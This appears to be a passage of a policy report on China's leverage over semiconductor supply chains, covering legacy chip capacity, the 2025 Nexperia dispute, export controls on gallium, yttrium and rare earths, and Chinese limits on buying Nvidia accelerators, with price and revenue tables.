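China probably has between a third and two-fifths of the world's capacity to make legacy chips. MITRE's *Legacy Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity* (2024) puts its share at 39.3 per cent, against 7.5 per cent for the United States. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* gives a lower figure of about 31 per cent at the end of 2023, up from 17 per cent in 2015, but it measures production, and factories do not always run at full capacity. Rhodium also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that China will have 39 per cent of capacity by 2027. MITRE found that China had built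 at least three-quarters of the world's new legacy capacity in every year since 2019.

AI servers need these chips mainly to regulate power. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and its processor runs at roughly one volt, so it needs a current of up to about 700 amps. Electricity enters the server at a much higher voltage, and power chips lower it in stages, using transistors that switch on and off hundreds of thousands of times a second. A controller keeps the voltage steady as the processor's workload changes. Another small chip starts the server, reads its temperatures and reports faults, and diodes protect the connectors from surges. A manufacturer that lacks one of these parts cannot ship the server, even if it already has the eight accelerators, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

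The AI boom has made such parts harder to get. Many power chips are still made on 8-inch wafers, which are older and smaller than the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. The ten largest foundries ran their 8-inch lines at nearly 90 per cent of capacity in 2026, up from about 80 per cent in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007, a trade publication. TrendForce attributes the increase partly to AI servers and expects total 8-inch capacity to keep shrinking through the first half of 2027.

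Server makers would nonetheless be among the last to run out. They can pay many times the normal price for a power transistor without adding much to the cost of a server, whereas a maker of kettles or cheap phone chargers cannot. The AI industry can probably outbid other users for any compatible part that exists. Carmakers will also pay a great deal to keep a production line running, but some still ran short in October 2025.

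### The Nexperia shortage

Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic components such as transistors and diodes. It ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Its revenue in 2024 was $2.06 billion, so the average product sold for less than two cents.

The company's factories in Hamburg and Manchester make the wafers. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, southern China, that cut the wafers into chips, then packaged and tested them, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Many of the chips then went back to customers in Europe. MOFCOM could therefore stop the sale of chips whose most difficult manufacturing steps took place in Germany and Britain.

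The dispute began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The list restricts a company's access to American goods and technology. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, had been on it since December 2024, so the new rule covered Nexperia too. The next day the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" and a threat to technological knowledge and capabilities in Europe. The minister could block or reverse company decisions, and for a year Nexperia needed permission to move parts of the business or dismiss executives, though normal production could continue.

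On 4 October MOFCOM prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components and sub-assemblies. Three days later an Amsterdam court, the Enterprise Chamber, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. The court also placed almost all the voting rights in Wingtech's Nexperia shares under an independent administrator.

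Carmakers had some stock and began looking for substitutes. A typical car contains hundreds of Nexperia's chips, but most are standard products. The French parts maker Valeo had found replacements for much of its range by 24 October, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Fight to Keep Going as Nexperia Chip Conflict Drags On* (2025). Volkswagen and the German parts maker ZF were still searching. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and ON Semiconductor made similar chips, but one missing component can stop production.

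Honda began reducing output in the United States and Canada on 27 October, 23 days after the Chinese ban. The next day it stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, which had made over 190,000 vehicles the year before, as Jiji Press' *Honda Halts Production at Mexico Plant amid Chip Shortage* (2025) reports. Honda later cut its planned annual sales in North America by 110,000 vehicles because of the shortage, according to WardsAuto. Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025) puts the expected cost at 150 billion yen. That is about 1.4 million yen, or roughly $9,000, for each of those vehicles.

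MOFCOM began to ease the ban after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October. It first offered to consider exemptions, then said on 6 November that it had approved some export licences. On 9 November it exempted chips for civilian use, but did not define "civilian" (Baptista, 2025, *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use*). On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, which its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls a constructive step in response to China's measures to restore supplies.

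The shortage of Nexperia chips continued after the ban. *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh on global automakers* (Chiang and Hsiao) describes disruption at three Bosch factories after the exemptions. At the factory in Braga, Portugal, about 2,500 of the 3,300 employees had their hours changed or took unpaid leave. Nissan's plant in Kyushu, Japan, cut production by 900 cars in one week and planned to cut another 1,400 the next.

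By then Nexperia had split in two. The Chinese unit no longer followed instructions from the headquarters in Nijmegen, and it could not get wafers from the European factories. The headquarters could not use the Dongguan plant. MOFCOM's exemptions could not undo the split, so the Chinese export ban did not cause all the lost production.

### Nexperia after the split

Each half of Nexperia has spent the past year replacing what the other used to supply. The Dutch side is expanding its packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. By October 2026 it had installed capacity for about 55 billion units a year, half of what the whole company used to ship, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). The Dutch side's third-quarter revenue was $389 million, about three-quarters of the whole company's quarterly average in 2024. It has also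 signed agreements with India's Tata Electronics and the American foundry Polar Semiconductor.

The Chinese side found domestic wafer makers and moved to 12-inch wafers, which yield more than twice as many chips as 8-inch ones. It began trial production in July and August and lowered some prices. The head of the unit told Yicai that its three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026.

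The separation has been expensive for both sides. The Dutch company Nexperia booked $1.18bn in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Shares in Wingtech, its owner, fell more than 70 per cent between January and mid-November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is also suing Wingtech for $2 billion, partly for building a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

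On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) puts the maximum fines at €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, where a court in Dongguan has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. According to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026), interim chief executive Stefan Tilger said that month that Nexperia and its Chinese operations could still reunite. But each side depends less on the other as it adds production lines.

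### How strong and how lasting the pressure would be

*China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (Chin, 2025) argues that the dispute overturned the assumption that older chips matter little strategically. That seems right, because a ban on one company's chips stopped car production on another continent in under four weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order in under seven.

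But China did not get all it wanted. The court's measures stayed in place after the Dutch government backed down, and Wingtech has still not regained control of Nexperia. The pressure fell largely on German, Japanese and American factories, whose governments could only urge the Dutch to compromise. MOFCOM relaxed the ban after about five weeks, so it is unclear from this case how well carmakers would have coped with a longer ban.

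A general ban on legacy chips would be much larger, but China's share of world capacity overstates how much foreigners would lose. Chinese factories sell many of their chips to Chinese companies, which build them into phones, cars and appliances. Ebrahimi (2024) expected demand in China to grow at a similar pace to capacity, and thought Chinese chips would mainly displace foreign ones inside the country. Those foreign suppliers could then serve customers elsewhere. But wafer capacity figures leave out dependence on Chinese packaging, which Nexperia's customers had even though its wafers came from Europe.

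Foreign makers could raise output within weeks by adding shifts and using idle machines, but in 2026 their 8-inch lines had little spare capacity. Adding packaging capacity takes longer, as Nexperia's year of rebuilding shows. A new wafer factory usually takes at least two years to build and equip, and carmakers must then test its chips before using them.

Money has been a bigger obstacle than technology to expanding legacy chip production outside China. In 2024 MITRE found chipmakers there reluctant to add capacity because margins were low and Chinese expansion threatened to push them lower. The AI boom has changed this somewhat. Foundries are raising prices, and some makers of power chips expanded in 2026. Industry insiders told Yicai that these companies were probably expanding partly to take over sales that Nexperia's Chinese unit had lost. Chinese foundries still account for nearly 70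 per cent of the expansion in legacy chips on 12-inch wafers. A Chinese export ban would raise prices further and give foreign companies the assured demand they have lacked.

China could therefore do great harm for several months by withholding legacy chips, but less in each year after that. It would lose exports, and some customers would never come back. The threat works best if it is brief and narrow, as it was with Nexperia, and each use gives buyers another reason to find a second supplier.

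### The proposed US ban on federal purchases

The US government is already trying to reduce its own exposure. Section 5949 of the annual defence act that Congress passed in 2022 bars federal agencies from buying products containing chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. On 17 February 2026, the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed a rule to implement the ban, which would take effect on 23 December 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

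The proposal covers almost everything an agency buys, including small purchases and off-the-shelf electronics. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) allows agencies to keep equipment they already have and buy spare parts for it. National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* points out that the proposal has no blanket ban on contractors using the chips in their own equipment, so they could continue using them in some of it.

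A company that sells the same laptop to the public and to federal agencies would have to make a separate version for the agencies or remove the Chinese chips from every laptop. Many companies would probably remove them from every laptop, so the ban could affect far more products than the government buys. Apple, for example, would have to keep CXMT's memory out of any device it wanted to sell to an agency. Manufacturers would also have to find out who made the small chips inside their products, which would help them prepare for a Chinese cut-off.

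The ban would make a Chinese embargo less harmful to American buyers, but China would also lose fewer sales by imposing one. The ban also leaves a large gap because it applies only to three named companies and their affiliates. Other Chinese foundries could keep supplying American manufacturers, and so could foreign chipmakers that package their products in China, as Nexperia did in Dongguan.

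## Restricting the materials that chips need

China has more power over the materials for chipmaking than over chips themselves. Nexperia's customers could replace many of its parts within weeks, but almost nobody outside China can refine yttrium, a metal used in coatings that protect the machines in chip factories. In November 2026, yttrium oxide cost about 185 times as much in North America as in China. So far the shortage has hurt the companies that make these coatings more than it has hurt chipmakers, and new refineries may begin to ease it in late 2027.

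### Where the materials go

An AI accelerator contains very little of the materials that China has restricted. Most of those materials go into the machines that make the chip, or into the power, cooling and network equipment around it.

| Material | Main uses in chipmaking and data centres | China's share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, efficient power transistors | 99% of primary production |
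| Germanium | Optical fibre, layers in fast transistors | About 60% of refining |
| Antimony | Treating silicon wafers, flame retardants in circuit boards and cables | About half of mining or somewhat more, and a larger share of refining |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings in etching machines | Most mining, about 99% of separation |
| Magnet rare earths (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium, terbium) | Motors, vacuum pumps, cooling fans, hard drives | About 60% of mining, 90% of refining |

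The gallium figure comes from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, and the magnet figures are the International Energy Agency's for 2024.

Yttrium has the most direct connection to advanced chips. Etching machines carve circuit patterns with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away the machine's parts. Particles flake off and can ruin the chips below. Wang (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, explains that toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium compounds to prevent this. The coatings wear out too, so chip factories still need yttrium after they buy the machines.

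Dysprosium and terbium help neodymium magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Chipmaking machines use these magnets in the motors that position wafers and in vacuum pumps.

China's advantage in rare earths is greater in refining than in ore. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* puts China's reserves at 44 million tonnes, against 21 million in Brazil and 6.3 million in Australia. Rare earths occur together in the ground and are chemically very similar, so a refinery has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of tanks to separate them. In each tank, a solvent takes up slightly more of one element than of its neighbours. The consultancy CRU, which Wang cites, estimates that China has about 99 per cent of the world's capacity to separate the heavier rare earths. Mines in Myanmar have long sent their ore to China for separation.

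Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Bauxite contains only about 50 parts per million of gallium, so a country needs a large aluminium industry to produce much. Schnebele estimates that China made 900 tonnes in 2025, while Japan and Russia, the only other producers, made 9 tonnes between them.

### Controls from 2023 to April 2025

China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any country in August 2023, and added antimony in September 2024. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued a notice aimed only at the United States. It prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. A second clause stopped almost all licences for exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to the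 United States. Anyone in any country who passes the restricted Chinese goods on to Americans can face legal action.

In February 2025 MOFCOM added export licence requirements for items related to tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. The indium controls matter to data centres because many of their longer optical links use indium phosphide lasers.

Since April 2025, China has required export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Neodymium is not on the list, but a neodymium magnet needs a licence if it contains dysprosium or terbium. The law firm Pillsbury notes that MOFCOM exempted electronic components and products made from controlled magnets. A Chinese factory can therefore export a finished cooling fan without a licence, while a foreign fan maker that buys only the magnet has to wait for one. This gives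 buyers a reason to keep more of their manufacturing in China.

According to the rare earth news site Asiatopro, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, judged that the April licences affected companies more than any other Chinese control. It based this on the number of enquiries it received in 2025. The October rules drew more attention than the April licences.

### The extraterritorial rule of October 2025

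On 9 October 2025 China announced six notices. Four added licence requirements for superhard materials, rare earth processing equipment, five more rare earths, and battery materials. A fifth controlled the know-how for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) went further by requiring foreign companies to get Chinese licences for goods they had made outside China.

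A Japanese company selling a vacuum pump to TSMC's Arizona factory, for example, would first check whether the pump is on the notice's list. The list covers certain rare earth magnets, any part or module containing them, and sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal from which a machine knocks off atoms to coat a wafer. If the pump's motor has a neodymium magnet containing dysprosium, the pump is on the list.

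The company would then have to find out where the dysprosium came from and what it was worth. If the controlled Chinese material made up 0.1 per cent or more of the pump's value, the company would need a MOFCOM licence to ship the pump from Japan to the United States. It would also have to give TSMC a declaration of the Chinese content, and TSMC would have to do the same if it passed the pump on.

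For a pump priced at $30,000, the threshold is $30. At the average export price for 2025 in Johnston (2026), *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, $30 buys about 125 grams of dysprosium oxide, enough for two or three kilograms of typical magnets. A pump might well contain less than that. But the motor inside it may cost only $500, so its threshold would be 50 cents, or about 2 grams. The rule would therefore cover many small parts shipped to toolmakers but exempt some of the finished machines.

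Chips are not on the list, and an AI accelerator contains no magnets, so the published rule would affect accelerators through the equipment and materials that foundries need. MOFCOM could add chips later, in which case an accelerator priced at $30,000 would reach the threshold with $30 of controlled Chinese content.

Exporting a listed product also required a licence if a foreign company had made it with Chinese rare earth technology, whatever its share of Chinese material. For example, an Australian refinery that used a Chinese separation process would have needed MOFCOM's permission to export terbium oxide made from Australian ore.

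MOFCOM would normally refuse applications for foreign military users and for companies covered by its control and watch lists. It would decide case by case on goods for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the machines and materials for producing either. It would also decide case by case on goods for research on AI with potential military uses. Every factory that makes Nvidia's processors produces logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, so MOFCOM would have had some control over their supply of pumps, motors and targets.

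The law firm Squire Patton Boggs told clients that some of these concepts should be familiar from American export controls. The United States also requires licences for foreign goods with enough controlled American content, but its usual threshold is 25 per cent ($7,500 of a $30,000 product), or 10 per cent ($3,000) for a few embargoed countries. Some sensitive items have no minimum. A separate American rule covers goods that foreigners make with American technology or equipment, which is why TSMC needs Washington's permission to make some chips for Chinese customers.

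China's threshold is far lower than America's, but its list is much shorter. China's rule would also be harder to obey, because American suppliers routinely tell customers how their products are classified, whereas a pump maker may be four or five transactions away from the refinery that produced its dysprosium.

No company has yet had to do this calculation, because China suspended the 0.1 per cent threshold and the provision on Chinese technology on 7 November 2025, before they were due to start on 1 December. Only the provision on re-exporting listed goods that originated in China took effect, and it applied for less than a month.

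### What is in force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) and antimony (2024) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium items (February 2025) | In force |
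| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| The six notices of October 2025, including the extraterritorial rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to Japanese military users (January 2026) | In force |

Both suspensions came out of the trade truce and were originally set to last about a year. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that China announced the first extension on 9 November. The extension covers all six October notices and began on 11 November, the day after the old suspension ended, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026).

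A MOFCOM notice dated 23 November 2026 extends the other suspension from 28 November to 27 January. The suspension applies only to the second clause of the December 2024 notice. The first clause's ban on exports to military users remains in place, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms.

China has suspended its ban on gallium exports, but Chinese suppliers still need a licence under the 2023 rules to sell it to American buyers. MOFCOM no longer has a standing instruction to refuse those licences. In November 2025 the US government expected China to issue general licences that would, in effect, remove the licensing requirements of April 2025. Johnston (2026), in *Yttrium*, found that a month later the controls still applied and only selected exporters had general licences.

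### Prices and shipments

High-purity yttrium oxide cost an average of $9 a kilogram in China in 2025 and about the same in November 2026, but the price elsewhere has risen far above that. TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (2026) reported a 150-fold gap in July. On 10 November, the European price was about $1,150 a kilogram, or 125 times the Chinese price, according to figures from the price agency Argus that Wang cites. A week later, North American buyers were paying about $1,650, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

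These figures come from different dates and probably different markets, so they don't establish a trend. But the Chinese price has barely moved, so the gap comes almost entirely from scarcity abroad. Ramón Barúa, the head of the mining company Aclara, thinks much of the yttrium now trading outside China left the country before the controls, but nobody knows how much of it remains.

The United States uses about 300 tonnes of yttrium a year. If it bought all of this as high-purity oxide, it would pay about $2.7 million at the Chinese price and nearly $500 million at the North American price. Chipmakers could afford their share at the higher price, but they would have difficulty finding a seller.

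Other materials have smaller price gaps. In November, dysprosium cost about 20 times as much outside China as inside it, gallium 12 times and terbium 8 times. The gallium gap persisted a year after China suspended its ban on sales to the United States, which suggests that the licences themselves still restrict supply.

Japan lost the most yttrium. Wang reports that its imports of yttrium oxide from China fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026. Purchases from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere brought its total to 294 tonnes, still about 70 per cent less than before. China shipped about 60 tonnes to the United States in March, none in May or June, and some again in July. Even licensed suppliers hesitated to ship, because they feared a customer might resell to a restricted user.

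Rare earth trade as a whole fell less. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) reports that in June 2026 exports to the United States fell 49 per cent from a year earlier and exports to Japan fell 43.8 per cent, while exports to the Netherlands rose 121.4 per cent. Some of the additional goods may have gone on to other countries, since Rotterdam is Europe's largest port, but the figures do not show where they ended up.

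The evidence of rerouting is better for gallium. The United States imported about 25 tonnes of the metal in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, although China's ban was in force until November. Primary producers outside China made only 9 tonnes combined that year. The rest must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or Chinese gallium that passed through other countries. Canada and Germany have been leading suppliers to the United States even though neither produces primary gallium.

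MOFCOM has since tried to close such routes. In June 2026 it added whistleblower channels and penalties for evasion (Gao, 2026, *China tightens export controls on strategic minerals with new whistleblower system*).

Shortly before the December 2024 ban, economists at the US Geological Survey modelled a complete halt to Chinese exports of gallium and germanium. They estimated that it would raise the gallium price by more than 150 per cent and reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, mostly because of gallium. That loss is only about 0.01 per cent of GDP.

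Much more material got through the actual ban than through the modelled one, and the average price of American gallium imports rose by only about 30 per cent in 2025. The 12-fold gap of November 2026 suggests that prices have since risen well above the model's estimate. The model also left out yttrium and the magnet materials, so its total is a poor guide to what all of China's controls could do together.

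The shortage has affected factories unevenly. In February 2026, two North American coating companies told Reuters that they had paused some production for lack of yttrium. One reserved its remaining stock for engine makers and other large customers. Yttrium also insulates the turbine blades in jet engines, so chipmakers are competing with the aircraft industry for it.

Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material for chipmaking machines in Fukuoka, and sell it back to Chinese customers. By August it had none to spare for those customers. The controls can deprive China's own chip industry of a product it buys from Japan.

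Chip production seems to have held up so far. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in the autumn that its output was unaffected. Wang points out that several companies stand between a yttrium trader and a chip factory, and that large customers often keep stockpiles. A chipmaker would therefore notice a shortage later than its suppliers, perhaps by many months.

### How long China can keep up the pressure

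Buyers who cannot get Chinese yttrium have few alternatives. Johnston finds that substitutes generally work much less well, that recycling is insignificant, and that the United States has no fully commercial plant for separating or refining the metal. American companies recover some gallium from chip production scrap, but none from old devices.

China can also make it harder to build alternatives. Notice 56, one of the suspended October notices, would require licences for the centrifuges, kilns and extraction tanks that a new refinery needs. In June 2026, MOFCOM put ten American entities on its control list, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies trying to rebuild an American rare earth industry. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* predicts that the listing will raise their costs and delay their projects.

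High prices are not enough to get refineries built, because lenders want to know what yttrium will cost in five years, and China could lower the price within weeks by approving more licences. China's unused gallium capacity is about 700 tonnes a year, almost 37 times US consumption, so China could easily undercut a new producer.

Governments have begun to guarantee prices, at taxpayers' expense, to protect refineries in case China floods the market. The US Department of Defense has promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The company booked $8.1 million under the agreement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?*.

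Stockpiling is cheaper because the quantities are so small. American industry uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year. That much would fit into little more than three cubic metres and cost about $11 million at 2025 import prices. At the end of 2025, consumers held only 3.4 tonnes, about two months' supply. A government could easily have bought several years' supply before 2023. Yttrium can no longer be stockpiled cheaply, because anyone who builds a stockpile now takes material from factories that need it.

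The first heavy rare earths from new suppliers outside China have arrived. The Japanese trading company Sojitz began importing dysprosium and terbium from a Malaysian refinery in October 2025, 14 years after it started working with the refinery's owner, Australia's Lynas. On 9 November 2026 USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado. But a demonstration plant makes little, and the larger projects will take longer. Sojitz expects more heavy rare earths from Malaysia, including yttrium, in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and Lynas plans to produce yttrium there by 2028. The French company Solvay has agreed to refine Brazilian material that contains yttrium, with shipments due to start in 2028.

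Gallium production outside China could recover sooner if prices stay high. Schnebele estimates that countries which have stopped production, including Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, still have about 100 tonnes of annual capacity. That is five times American consumption, though some of these plants have been idle for a decade or more. New projects are under way in Australia, Canada, Greece and South Korea, and the Greek company Metlen planned to reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028.

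China's position is therefore likely to remain strong through 2027 and then weaken, faster for gallium than for yttrium and the heavy magnet metals. Chipmakers should be among the first to benefit from new supply, because they need little and can pay a lot. Until then, their protection against shortages depends on how much coated equipment and raw material they and their suppliers have in stock, and few of them publish those figures.

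## Refusing to buy American chips

China can also restrict chips by refusing to buy them. Chinese companies accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue until early 2025, but only 7 per cent in the first half of its current financial year. American export controls caused much of that drop, but since the summer of 2025 Chinese officials have also kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. In late 2026 they were allowing in only small numbers of H200s, for training AI models.

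Refusing to buy American chips costs American companies sales, whereas a ban on exporting Chinese accelerators would hardly affect them. The refusal also brings business to Chinese chipmakers, since a company that cannot get Nvidia's chips has to order from Huawei or one of its smaller rivals. And it doesn't require a new law. Beijing has published few of its limits on Nvidia's chips, so it can tighten or relax them without openly breaking the trade truce.

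### Published decisions on Micron, Nvidia and Qualcomm

China's first major refusal was of memory chips made by the American company Micron. In March 2023, less than six months after the first American controls on advanced chips, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a security review of Micron's products. On 21 May it announced that they had failed and that operators of critical information infrastructure, such as telecoms and transport networks, had to stop buying them. The regulator never published the security problems it claimed to have found. Micron estimated that it could lose about half its sales to customers based in China, or a little over a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

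The decision did not apply to phones or cars, but Micron never recovered in Chinese data centres. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company planned to stop supplying those data centres with server chips. Memory was an easy first target for China because Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese makers all sold compatible products, whereas Nvidia's chips are harder for customers to replace.

In December 2023 China's government published purchasing guidelines that steer its own offices towards computers with approved processors, all from Chinese companies. The guidelines mainly affected Intel and AMD.

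China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, has used merger law against Nvidia. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes network equipment, on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. It opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls, and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the law. Game Industry Library's *nvidia 10 k fy2025 february 2026* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's annual report, explains that the alleged violation was selling degraded products in China to comply with American export controls. If that reasoning stands, Nvidia cannot comply with both countries' rules.

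Qualcomm's case began on 10 October 2025, the day after China announced its rare earth rules. The regulator accused the company of failing to report its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let cars communicate with each other. A month earlier, MOFCOM had opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips, which process signals such as sound and regulate voltage.

These three investigations exposed American chip sellers to possible fines or duties and gave Beijing something to concede in negotiations, but none of them stopped Chinese companies from buying American chips. In November 2025, the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of the truce. Three months later, Nvidia still listed the antitrust finding as a risk.

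### Unpublished guidance in 2025

Washington reversed its ban on the H20 in July 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to control or spy on it. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The regulator announced that meeting publicly, but the measures that followed became public only through unnamed sources. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had advised Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had designed for China. In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers at major ports were inspecting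 chip shipments, at first to make sure companies had stopped ordering these products and later to catch smuggled chips too.

Nvidia's sales figures make the reports believable. In August 2025 the company thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. By the end of its financial year in January, it had sold about $60 million under the new American licences.

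That autumn the restrictions reportedly spread to whole data centres. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report, describes guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. They would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Before breaking ground, a private company in one north-western province suspended a data centre that was to use Nvidia chips.

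The guidance could cover most new data centres in China or only a few. Reuters' two sources did not know whether it applied nationwide, and they did not identify the regulator that issued it. AI data centres in China have received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most Chinese data centres have received some. Yet Beijing let several internet companies import H200s in 2026, so either those companies' data centres have no state funding or officials make exceptions.

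### The H200 in 2026

After Washington agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, reports from China conflicted. In January Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents the chip could not enter the country. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved several hundred thousand. In late February Nvidia told investors that it had earned nothing from its H200 licence and did not know whether China would allow any imports. In mid-July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

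That month Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to the technology publication The Information. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference, or running trained models. China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

Even fewer chips arrived. By early November, several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. James puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Beijing was therefore letting in about a tenth of the American maximum.

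The figure of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong comes from the same Reuters report and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An H200 costs well over $20,000, so 600,000 would have brought in more than $12 billion. Hardly any had arrived by mid-July, and Nvidia recorded only $2.4 billion from licensed sales of the H200 and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, enough for at most 120,000 H200s. Reuters' sources may have overestimated the stockpile, or Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold.

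Nvidia announced its halt in shipments on 17 November. AsiaOne reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had no current plans to send more but did not say whether the halt was permanent. Kress had taken over the week before from Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Washington for months to allow the sales.

### Nvidia's revenue from China

The table combines annual figures from Nvidia's *Segment Information* with half-year figures from a later Nvidia filing. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January.

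| Period | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which the company then counted by billing address, fell from 26 per cent in the year to January 2022, before the American controls, to 21 per cent a year later.

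The American ban on the H20 caused the initial drop in Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers, and China's refusal to buy the chip helped to prevent a recovery. Chinese customers spent $9.7 billion with Nvidia in the quarter to April 2025, the month the ban began, and $4.0 billion in the next quarter. Washington then allowed the chip again, but Chinese customers spent only $6.0 billion over the following two quarters combined, less than 5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Judging by Nvidia's expectations, the refusal cost it between $2 billion and $5 billion in the first of those two quarters.

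Sales then rose to $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, before the first H200s had entered China under the new import licences. This was possible because the figures are based on where the buyer has its headquarters, so they include accelerators that Chinese companies install in data centres abroad. They also include graphics cards for gamers, computers for cars, and sales to Chinese server makers whose own customers may be foreign. Revenue from accelerators used inside China was much lower, although Nvidia doesn't publish it.

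Nvidia has kept growing despite the lost sales. Its total revenue more than tripled in two years, and it has had trouble making enough chips for its other customers. In August Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre processors in China. The $2.4 billion it then earned from licensed chips equalled about 2 per cent of that forecast. China's refusal would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere weakened and left it with unsold chips.

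### The share of Chinese chipmakers

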